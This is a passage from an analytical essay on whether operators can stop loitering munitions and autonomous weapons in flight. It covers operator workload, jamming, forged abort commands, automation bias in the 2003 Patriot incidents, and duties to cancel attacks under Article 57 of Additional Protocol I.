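These calculations hold only if the operator is watching the right weapon. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) cites a claim by the Polish manufacturer WB Group that one operator can "effectively control" up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. It warns that controlling so many could overload the operator, especially when time is short.

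Suppose the operator checks ten video feeds in turn, looking at each for four seconds. If the bus appears on a feed just after the operator has looked away, 36 seconds pass before the operator sees that feed again. Adding the ten seconds from the earlier example brings the time needed to stop the munition to 46 seconds, during which it can dive almost 3.7 kilometres. An alarm could draw the operator's attention sooner, but only if software can recognise the problem.

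An operator may also have to deal with several problems one at a time. Suppose three munitions, each 25 seconds from impact, need stopping. The operator takes eight seconds to notice each problem and decide what to do. Each command takes two more seconds to work, during which the operator can turn to the next munition. The operator stops the first munition after 10 seconds and the second after 18, but the command to the third would take effect after 26 seconds, one second too late.

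Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel on a similar task. Each participant monitored 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. Participants with 16 missiles performed significantly worse on three measures and were less aware of the situation. Performance also fell once participants were busy more than about 70% of the time. The experiment is old, and its participants were redirecting missiles rather than aborting strikes, so the 16-missile result does not apply to other weapons. The 70% threshold is more useful because it suggests that a supervisor needs spare time to be able to react.

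A single command that stops every munition would remove the queue. But it would also cancel attacks that are going as planned, so an operator might hesitate longer before sending it.

### Which loitering munitions can a person call off?

Bode and Watts collected public information on 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired by 2023. Manufacturers or analysts say most of them have an "abort/wave-off" capability. The Harpy, AIV/CAVV's example of a weapon nobody can stop, is therefore unusual among modern loitering munitions.

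Its successor, the Harop, adds a camera and a two-way data link, which let an operator change its route, inspect a target on video and order the attack. According to Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes both weapons, the operator can also abort the attack and then use the same munition to attack again.

| Munition | How it finds its target | What can end an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harpy | Matches radar signals to set frequencies | The radar falling silent |
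| Harpy NG, a newer version | The same, over a wider range of frequencies | If it does not find its target, it can ditch in a set area or attack a secondary target |
| Chien Hsiang, from Taiwan | Detects radar signals, possibly without a human in the loop | The radar falling silent |
| Harop, when guided by camera | The operator selects the target on video | A command from the operator |
| Kargu-2, as its maker now describes it | The operator carries out the strike | The operator |

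Even the Harpy is not a clear-cut case. Around 2000, IAI was developing a data link for it so that people could designate targets remotely. It is not publicly known whether every Harpy in service lacks such a link, or how its users operate it.

"Abort" can also mean less than it appears to. Bode and Watts describe the capability as a way to call off a strike if circumstances change between the detection of a target and the authorisation of the strike, which may amount to little more than declining to attack. In IAI's description of the Harop, the operator can abort an attack that has already begun. A buyer who wants to protect the bus in the last kilometre needs this second ability.

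Most of this evidence comes from brochures and press reports. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, Watts and Bode (2023) acknowledge that they have neither used the weapons nor watched tests of them, and that they don't know what rules armed forces follow when operating them. They call their entries indicative rather than definite. The catalogue is good evidence that manufacturers consider an abort capability worth advertising, but much weaker evidence that the capability works in battle.

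STM, the maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, changed its description of the operator's role within a few years. In 2018 it promoted the Kargu-2 as an autonomous attack drone with autonomous and manual modes. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. STM then stressed that the operator fully controls each strike and that the drone's autonomy serves only for navigation. The panel covered the matter in one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages, and nobody has publicly established which mode the forces in Libya used.

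At least eight of the 24 munitions appear to have software for recognising targets or other objects. Bode and Watts think the munitions they examined have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without further human intervention. If they are right, an abort capability may depend on a setting as well as on hardware, and an inspector who tests it cannot be sure that a crew will leave it switched on.

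### Autonomy is most useful where the link is weakest

Radio links fail because of distance, terrain and jamming. In Ukraine, where both sides constantly jam each other, armies have had to decide how much a weapon should do without a link.

Drone units in Ukraine mainly use software for the end of the flight. A pilot guides a small first-person-view (FPV) drone by video and chooses a target, and the software then steers the drone into it. This guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) think tank figures cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. One or two drones can often achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

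The software improves the hit rate because it does not need a stable radio link or a very skilled pilot. The website Trench Art reports that the software can guide a drone to its target even after the operator has lost contact. Ukrainian units began using it widely on FPV drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. If a drone keeps attacking after losing contact, nobody can stop it during that part of the flight. It resembles a fire-and-forget missile in that a person has already chosen its target.

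How much control the operator gives up depends on when the software takes over. Suppose an FPV drone flies at 30 metres per second and a person needs ten seconds to stop it. Even with a perfect link, the operator could not prevent a strike in the last 300 metres, so software that takes over at that point removes almost none of the operator's ability to stop the attack. If it takes over three kilometres out, the drone flies for another 100 seconds, and a stop command could still have worked during about the first 90. A major in a Ukrainian drone regiment told journalists that his unit's drones steer themselves only over the last metres and do not select targets without an operator, according to Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*.

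Other accounts support him. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*.

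One reported test went much further, using drones that attacked without any connection to an operator. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about ten quadcopters that his company had supplied for a trial about two years earlier. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front in around ten minutes and then entered "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets and attacked them. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," he said. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) reproduces the passage.

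These drones flew at an average of five to eight metres per second, slow enough to give their crews far more time than the examples above require. But the crews could not use that time, because they had no picture that could show a problem and no way to send a command. If civilians had been in the search area, nobody could have known before the strike.

The evidence that the drones killed anyone is weak. Channel 24 reports that the crews later sent piloted drones to look at the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No video of the attack is public. Kokhanovskyy makes the drones, so he has a commercial interest in their reputation. Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The lack of a link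 therefore makes an attack hard to investigate as well as hard to stop.

He said that nobody had used the system more widely. Ukrainian rules require a human to make the final decision to strike. There are also practical reasons for restraint. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, citing Ars Technica, notes that drones told to attack anything in an area may hit civilians or the army's own soldiers.

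Some drones avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries video back to the pilot and commands to the drone. The pilot can call off an attack as long as the cable stays intact, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. A Ukrainian drone pilot told Euromaidan Press that he expected such drones to become more common. His unit had tested AI targeting and found it "raw, unfinished tech" that coped poorly with moving targets.

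### Stopping without a command

Designers can also build in limits that work when the link does not. Each of them prevents some harm, and each leaves a gap.

| Mechanism | What it does | What it fails to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time limit | Ends the search after a set period | A wrong strike before the time is up |
| Area limit | Keeps the weapon within set boundaries | A wrong strike inside them, or outside them if the weapon misjudges its position |
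| Self-destruction | Destroys the weapon after a set time or a failed attack | Anything that happens earlier, and harm from the explosion or debris |
| Return on loss of signal | Sends the weapon home | A wrong strike while the link works, if nobody notices the problem |
| Disarming on loss of signal | Makes the warhead harmless | The same, and damage from the crash |
| Abort by the weapon's own sensors | Breaks off when the target no longer fits its description | Any danger that the sensors do not register |

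A commander can set time and area limits with a map and a clock. A shorter search gives a bus less time to drive into the area, but neither limit provides a way to stop the attack if one does.

A sensor can react only to what it measures. The Chien Hsiang reportedly breaks off when a radar falls silent and circles in case the radar starts up again. This keeps the munition from flying at a target it can no longer detect. If the radar keeps transmitting, the munition attacks whether or not a bus is next to the radar.

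A weapon that recognised the bus by itself would be much more useful. IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021) even includes this ability in its definition of LAWS, which must be able to abort an engagement because of civilian casualties, for example. The Dutch definition depends on whether a *human* can stop the attack, so a weapon could meet both definitions if nobody could call it off but it could call itself off. AIV/CAVV expected most weapons to remain incapable of this for ten years. That period has passed, but the published evidence from Ukraine concerns software that finds and follows targets, with little on software that reliably recognises a reason not to strike.

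The hardest choice is what a weapon should do when it loses its signal. If it turns back or disarms itself, an enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it carries on, jamming removes human control when the situation on the ground may have changed. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a similar choice for KrattWorks drones. When one loses its satellite-navigation signal, it can return home or fly on through the jamming until the signal comes back.

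An army could reasonably choose, mission by mission, what a munition does if it loses its link to the operator. It might let the munition continue over open sea, where few civilians are likely to be near a warship, and have it turn back over a town. The operator would then give up the power to stop an attack where that power matters less. This works only if the commander's information about the area is still accurate when the link fails.

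### Can an enemy use the stop command?

If a command can stop a weapon, a forged command might stop it too. In an older debate about nuclear missiles, General Power of the US Strategic Air Command objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the missiles. According to a passage quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, Strategic Air Command refused to put such mechanisms on operational missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to detonate them all in flight. Missiles on test flights usually did carry explosives, so that a safety officer could destroy one that strayed off course.

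In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel argued that the United States and the Soviet Union should be able to destroy their own missiles after an accidental or unauthorised launch. He pointed out that the two countries had agreed in 1971 to make every effort to destroy such a weapon or render it harmless. Yet the US government had never deployed a way to do so remotely.

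Frankel's proposed system would detect a launch, report it to a control centre, let the authorities decide whether to abort, and send a destruct signal to the missile, normally by satellite. It would also inform other countries in real time, because the targeted country would see the missile on its radar and might retaliate before it knew that the danger had passed. He therefore thought that secretly disarming the warhead, though the cheapest and simplest method, could not be the only option, since the other country would need proof that the missile was no longer a threat.

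Detecting a launch, confirming that it was unauthorised and ordering the missile's destruction could easily take longer than its engines burn, so Frankel favoured destroying the warheads later, high above the Earth. For cruise missiles, which take hours to reach their targets, he suggested that a command could disarm the weapon or divert it to an uninhabited area.

Frankel responded to the fear of forged commands mainly by proposing codes. Each missile would carry a secret random number and destroy itself only if it received the same number. A number with 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted no more than 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing the code. To guard against spies, the authorities could change the codes regularly and split them between separate storage sites.

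None of this reduces the risk to zero, and Frankel quotes McGeorge Bundy, the former US national security adviser, as saying that a president would want to hear there was no risk. So Frankel added a "disable code", which the leadership could send once it had irrevocably decided to attack. This second code would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism, so that neither side could stop the missile. Frankel wanted people to be able to stop unauthorised launches, but was willing to give up that ability for launches the leadership had chosen.

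Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea of stopping missiles after launch, mainly because it would make the weapons more complex and less reliable. Another risk was that leaders who could recall missiles would launch them more readily. Frankel acknowledged that a president might "play chicken" with nuclear weapons, but he considered this unrealistic. *Strategic Defenses* (2019), however, citing a 1990 report, judges measures such as destruct-after-launch systems far cheaper and more reliable than a defence against accidental launches.

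Frankel makes a good case that a government can protect a stop command against forgery. His case is less helpful for munitions on a modern battlefield, because an enemy who can't forge the command may still be able to block it. Frankel could largely set this problem aside because he expected an accidental launch to happen outside an all-out attack, with communications intact, but a loitering munition may be flying over a front line where signals are jammed.

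The purpose differs too. A commander who has authorised a munition may still want to stop it, for example because a bus has arrived at the target. A disable code would remove that option, so the commander would have to accept the remaining risk of someone misusing the stop command throughout the flight. For a single munition this risk seems tolerable, since the army would usually lose only one weapon to a forged command. The risk is more serious if one command can stop hundreds of munitions.

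### Will the operator see that something is wrong?

Even with a working radio link, an operator won't stop an attack that they believe is going well. This happened in the 2003 Iraq war, in the best-known failures of a supervised weapon. On 23 March, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed.

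The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That is far longer than the eight seconds for noticing and deciding in the earlier examples, but the crew had little reason to use the full minute. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft, because its flight path was changing.

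On 2 April another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of an American F/A-18, which the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance and found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The board thought this style of operation suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriots had faced only nine ballistic missile attacks in the war, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties.

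With these numbers, trusting the machine is riskier than it seems. If the system correctly recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones over the whole war. Nearly a third of its alarms would then concern friendly aircraft. This error rate is hypothetical, and many flights never came near a Patriot, but the calculation shows that an operator can have good reason to doubt an individual alarm even from a very accurate system.

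The Patriot cases also suggest that being near an older defensive weapon may not be enough for its users to know when to stop it. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that users located with such a system can notice changes around them and deactivate it if necessary. This is plausible for a gun on a ship in open water. But the Patriot crew were close to their launcher and far from the Tornado, and nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it.

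Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice *automation bias*. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

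Either kind of error could keep an operator from stopping a weapon. The operator may fail to notice the bus because no alarm has sounded, or may see something odd on the video and still defer to the computer's label. However, the experiment tested students in a laboratory rather than trained soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers. It is therefore better evidence that people tend to make these errors than of how often an air-defence crew would make them.

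More recent research suggests that over-reliance on AI varies with how much people know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to a new weapon could therefore make operators trust it more without making them better at supervising it.

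Bode and Watts describe a related difficulty with automated weapons, which is that operators have to understand more even though they do less. An operator who rarely has to intervene still needs to know how the system works, where it is likely to fail, and what a failure looks like on the screen, but gets little practice at this when the system works correctly for long periods.

Operators who are simply taught to distrust a defensive weapon will shoot down fewer friendly aircraft but let more real missiles through. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx gun was in standby mode. Operators can reduce both errors only if they know something the machine has not taken into account, such as the planned route of a returning Tornado, and have enough time to act on it.

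## Does the law of war require that an attack can be stopped?

The law of war requires people to call off an attack once they learn that it would be unlawful. No general rule requires every weapon to have an abort capability, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty to call off attacks implies such a requirement. The answer matters most for weapons such as the Harpy, which can search for a target long after its crew has lost the ability to stop it.

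Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that the target has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If a bus parks beside a radar, only the last ground can apply. The radar is still a military objective, so the operator has to compare the likely deaths on the bus with the value of destroying the radar. A full bus may well make the strike unlawful, but the presence of civilians doesn't do so automatically.

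Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, as a speaker from the Israeli armed forces pointed out in personal remarks published by IIHL (2021), an institute of humanitarian law in Sanremo. The speaker accepted that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires some precautions in attack, but noted disagreement about their exact scope. The duties of Israel, which makes the Harpy, therefore depend on customary law, whose content is less certain than the text of Article 57.

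### Who has to stop the attack

Article 57(2)(a), on verifying targets and choosing weapons, is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but Article 57(2)(b) does not specify whom it binds. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, concludes that it binds members of the armed forces at every level, especially those who carry out the attack, because they may learn things the planners did not know. In his example, an aircrew sent to bomb a command centre sees a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. The crew must hold off, report the emblem and ask for confirmation that the target is military. If nobody can confirm this, they may not attack.

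A person far down the chain may know very little about the target. According to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a guide to the law of cyber operations, someone who merely delivers a cyber weapon on instructions has to verify only what is feasible in the circumstances. They must still act on any information suggesting that the attack would be unlawful (quoted in Jensen, 2020, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*).

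Some commentators would excuse individual soldiers from judging proportionality in large operations. For example, an army may have to destroy every bridge over a river to halt an enemy advance. A pilot who considers only one bridge might think the civilian harm excessive, even though the operation as a whole is proportionate. These commentators conclude that only those who gave the orders should be criminally responsible. Quéguiner replies that the planners may have made a mistake or missed something. A tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under the bridge must at least suspend his attack until they can leave or until his superiors, told of the civilians, confirm the order.

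The supervisor of an autonomous weapon could face the same problem. The ICRC accepts that strikes on several radars may form part of one attack on an air-defence system, and that a commander may then take the wider attack into account when judging the advantage of each strike. A supervisor who watches a single munition may not know how much destroying its target radar would contribute to the wider attack. The supervisor therefore needs either that information or an instruction to break off first and ask afterwards. Breaking off loses little if the munition can attack again.

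### When something "becomes apparent"

The duty to cancel depends on what people know, and a crew is less likely to learn that something is wrong if its weapon sends nothing back. Read by itself, Article 57(2)(b) would therefore demand less of crews who know less. An operator who saw the bus over a video link would have to stop the attack, while a crew with no picture would not.

Other parts of Article 57 make it harder for attackers to avoid the duty to cancel by staying uninformed. Attackers must take "constant care" to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify their targets. The ICRC infers that commanders must collect and analyse information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It adds that advance instructions are not a sufficient precaution on their own, because the duty to cancel continues after commanders give them.

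It is less clear how much an attacker has to know before something is "apparent". On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica that their crews took for a military convoy. The convoy contained refugees, and about 70 to 75 people died. A committee set up by the prosecutor's office of the ICTY, the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, later reviewed the campaign. According to its reconstruction, someone expressed doubt at about 12:40 because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. One F-16 apparently dropped three more bombs between 12:35 and 12:45, and the order to suspend attacks until someone could verify the target seems to have come at around 13:00.

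The committee nevertheless wrote that the attack stopped as soon as anyone suspected that civilians were present. It apparently did not count the earlier remark about the convoy's size as such a suspicion. Quéguiner also thinks the planners acted properly once they had doubts, but he adds that they could still be liable for not having doubts before the first wave of attacks.

This standard may be too lenient. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in cases of doubt, that people are civilians and that objects normally used by civilians are civilian. An attacker who has serious doubts but no proof should therefore pause if possible. A munition already in its dive also leaves far less time than the twenty minutes between the remark and the order, so doubt has to be enough for the operator to act without waiting for a superior.

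### Feasible for whom, and when?

The duty in Article 57(2)(b) to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack is not expressly limited to what is feasible, although the duty to verify targets is. Under the customary version of the rule, which the ICRC follows, attackers must do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. The difference between the two versions probably matters little, because nobody thinks the law requires a gunner to recall a shell already fired.

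Whether the law requires that an attack can be stopped depends largely on when feasibility is judged. After launch, nobody can feasibly cancel a Harpy's attack, so the duty to cancel has no effect. But before launch, it may have been feasible for the commander to choose a weapon with a data link, and Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons. The ICRC therefore argues that if another weapon would have allowed a precaution, a commander cannot excuse its absence by saying that an autonomous weapon made it impossible. In some circumstances the commander may have to use a weapon without autonomy, or an autonomous one that a person can quickly deactivate.

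Lawyers have had a similar argument about precision-guided bombs. Danielle Infeld wrote in 1992 that the law does not require attackers to use the most discriminating weapon, and an Australian military manual took a somewhat more qualified view in 1994. Yoram Dinstein, a legal scholar, objected to holding well-equipped states to a higher standard than poor ones. Quéguiner, who discusses all three, thinks states need not buy the most precise weapons available, but must use the ones they own when practically possible.

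By the same reasoning, a state need not buy munitions with an abort capability. But a commander who has both Harpies and Harops should use the Harop if its data link is likely to spare civilians. Military considerations could justify the Harpy instead, for example if jamming would make the Harop useless. A state that buys only munitions that nobody can stop would therefore have a lighter duty than one that owns both kinds. That is a good reason for a separate rule on design, but it does not show that existing law contains one.

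### The train at Grdelica

On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia, which NATO regarded as part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. An operator in the aircraft steered the bomb using a video image on a small screen. Just before impact the operator saw movement on the bridge but could no longer divert the bomb, and it hit a passenger train. The operator then launched a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and this bomb hit it too. The attack killed at least ten people and injured at least 15.

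General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said that the operator had seen the train with less than a second to go. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who later studied NATO's video, concluded that there had been considerably more time. According to Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia*, a German newspaper reported that NATO had shown the video at three times its real speed, so that each second on screen represented three seconds of flight. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, explained that analysts sped up the footage because they had so much to review.

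After examining both accounts, the ICTY committee thought that even on Wenz's estimate the operator probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, in a fast aircraft and while doing several things at once. It found that he had aimed at the bridge and failed to recognise the train in time, and it saw no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb. Seven seconds would be too short under the ten-second budget used earlier for a loitering munition. This operator was already watching the picture and steering the bomb, so he might have reacted faster, but he was also concentrating on his aim point. The bomb hit the train even though he could steer it for most of its flight.

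The operator could have stopped the second attack by not launching the bomb, so reaction time was not the main problem. The committee's members disagreed about whether launching it showed an element of recklessness, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. Amnesty International argued that the crew should have stopped once the train had been hit, and that the attack appeared to violate Article 57. This argument is strong because Clark himself said that the operator knew he had hit the train, so the presence of civilians was apparent before the second launch. The operator might have had reasons to think that destroying the bridge still justified the risk to survivors, but he had to weigh that risk or refer the decision to someone who could.

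The committee's decision is weak evidence of what Article 57 requires. It was advising a prosecutor on whether to investigate individuals for crimes, and a state can violate the duty to take precautions even if nobody has committed a crime. Schwabach, in *NATO's War in Kosovo and the Final Report to the Prosecutor*, notes that the prosecutor's office does not make rules, although its actions may give some guidance on how the law will develop. When it discussed the bridge, the committee also did not consider whether NATO should have chosen a weapon or a time of day that would have made the train easier to avoid.

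The pause between the two bombs was a chance to stop the attack, even if neither bomb could be aborted after release. An autonomous weapon that strikes several targets in a row without contacting its crew gives them no such chance between strikes. This may be one reason to limit how many times a weapon can attack, as the ICRC recommends, even if each strike would be too fast for anyone to stop.

### Can precautions end at launch?

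Those who think that the law requires some power to stop an attack argue that the duty to cancel attacks would achieve little if armies could freely choose weapons that make cancelling impossible. The ICRC bases its call for supervision and timely deactivation on this duty.

However, it also accepts weapons that make themselves harmless, provided they have a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. So even the ICRC does not claim that every autonomous weapon that cannot be recalled is unlawful. The ICRC also says that states disagree about which limits already follow from existing law, and gives this as a reason for a new treaty.

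The opposing argument is that a commander can complete the necessary precautions before launch, and that the duty to cancel applies afterwards only if somebody has the means to comply. When states negotiated Article 57 between 1974 and 1977, soldiers could not call back most of what they fired, and the negotiators can hardly have meant to outlaw artillery. Quéguiner, who reads the duty to cancel broadly, writes that attackers will usually cancel before the first bombs fall. Precision guidance sometimes allows them to do so later. In April 1999, for example, NATO described a pilot who had launched a weapon at a radar, noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods.

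Jensen, an American law professor, goes further and argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out, so a machine might one day do it as well as a person or better. He quotes a 2019 address by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who called human control a useful means of applying the law but said it should not be "an end in itself". The United Kingdom has made the related argument that human control comes from many safeguards throughout a weapon's development and use, so regulators should not focus only on particular functions.

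Jensen also relies on an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot flies to a target that military staff, including a lawyer, have already checked. Clouds hide the target, so the pilot has to trust the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. Ekelhof concludes that control over an attack is spread among many people. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon does not have to check everything personally. But until the pilot releases the weapon, someone with new information can radio the pilot and call off the attack. The crew of a Harpy loses this option at launch, even though the munition may not choose a target until much later.

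His argument also supports using the Harpy less than it seems to. He writes that states may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot apply precautions. If no person can cancel the attack, the machine would have to recognise that the attack had become unlawful, and a munition that senses only radar signals cannot detect a bus. Jensen could reply that the commander took the precautions before launch. The lawfulness of the attack would then depend on how well the commander could predict the next few hours rather than on what the machine can do. The comparison with artillery is weakest here, because a gunner usually has to predict only the next minute or so.

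People must keep watching for changes after launch, as far as they feasibly can, whether the attack legally begins when a person activates the weapon or when a target triggers it. The ICRC takes the first view and treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that begins at activation. On this view, a six-hour search falls entirely within the attack, so the duty to cancel applies throughout. A lawyer might instead argue that the attack begins only when a target triggers the weapon. The commander would still have to take precautions during the search, because the attack would lie ahead and, as Quéguiner notes, attackers must update their information if time passes between planning and attack.

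Existing law is better read as sometimes allowing a commander to use a weapon nobody can stop, but only under tighter limits. Suppose a munition is searching for a radar, and each hour of searching adds one percentage point to the chance that civilians will be beside the radar when the munition strikes. A six-hour search then carries a 6% risk. If an operator could call off six in ten of the strikes that would endanger civilians, the risk would fall to 2.4%. A commander whose munition can't be stopped could reach the same figure by limiting the search to two hours and 24 minutes.

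These numbers are invented, and the law sets no maximum percentage. A risk of 2.4% might be acceptable for an important radar and one passing car, but unacceptable for a minor radar beside a school. Still, the example shows how a shorter search can replace some of the protection of being able to abort the attack. It also shows why a weapon that cannot be recalled is not lawful everywhere a supervised weapon would be.

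### Mines and torpedoes

Since at least 1907, states have regulated weapons that cannot be recalled. They have usually required these weapons to become harmless by themselves, rather than requiring a remote command that can stop them.

| Treaty | Weapon | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Unanchored contact mine | Becomes harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
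| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Anchored contact mine | Becomes harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring |
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | Torpedo | Becomes harmless if it misses its mark |
| CCW Amended Protocol II, 1996 | Anti-personnel mine delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft | No more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days; no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days |
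| CCW Amended Protocol II, 1996 | Other mine delivered from a distance, such as an anti-vehicle mine | As far as feasible, has self-destruction or self-neutralization, and a backup that deactivates it when it no longer serves its military purpose |

If an army scatters 1,000 anti-personnel mines, up to 100 may still be live after 30 days because their self-destruction mechanisms failed. By day 120, at most one may still work, so the backup has to deactivate at least 99 of those 100.

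Amended Protocol II lets armies that lay anti-personnel mines by hand use either mines that meet these figures or longer-lasting ones inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons offers a similar alternative, and its description of the backup closely follows the rule on anti-vehicle mines.

The precedents support the view that a weapon can be lawful even if nobody can recall it. In 1907 states required that a torpedo stop being a danger to other ships once it had missed, but they did not require navies to be able to call it back. Still, states demanded built-in limits like this one, which counts against the idea that a careful decision before launch is always enough.

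Most of these limits reduce the danger from a weapon after it has served its purpose or gone astray. They do little to prevent it from striking the wrong target while it is working as intended. A mine that explodes under a child on its second day may have met the 30-day standard. In 1997 a large majority of states decided that such restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them.

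A defender of the Harpy could fairly say that a mine lies for weeks where civilians walk, whereas a loitering munition searches for hours and attacks radars. This difference is a reason to accept short searches for clearly military targets, but not a long search in a town, which would make the munition much more like a mine.

### When a launch becomes indiscriminate

Under Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. An attack is not indiscriminate merely because nobody can stop it after launch. A gunner who aims a shell at a tank has directed it at a specific military objective, even though the shell cannot be stopped once fired.

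A Harpy is a more complicated case because its commander chooses only a type of target. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to send a weapon to attack troop carriers if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It takes the same view if the commander does not know what other objects might trigger the weapon, which it compares to blind firing.

Being able to stop an attack does not necessarily make such a launch lawful. Suppose that one in five vehicles matching the target profile is civilian, and that a supervisor recognises nine out of ten of these in time to stop the attack. The weapon would still attack a civilian vehicle in 2% of its matches. The commander cannot simply assume that the supervisor will achieve nine out of ten, because this depends on workload, time and how readily people defer to a machine.

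Restricting the type of target solves part of the problem. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as warships, tanks and military radars. A military radar is unlikely to become a civilian object during a search, so the attack is unlikely to need cancelling for that reason. But civilians can still arrive near the radar, which could make the expected civilian harm excessive. The ICRC therefore also wants to limit these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

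Such limits work poorly for weapons aimed at people, because a soldier can surrender or lose consciousness within seconds, and the law then forbids attacking him. If the weapon cannot detect this and no human can intervene, it will attack him anyway. The ICRC recommends banning these weapons and warns that using them on a large scale could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

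The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft ban on using LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. Under that wording, too, the lawfulness of using a weapon that nobody can stop would depend on where it is used.

### What a weapons review can settle

A weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers use in "some or all circumstances", so reviewers have to consider how the armed forces will normally use the weapon. If a loitering munition has no abort capability, they could approve its use only for certain targets, areas and search times, and the commander would have to respect those limits.

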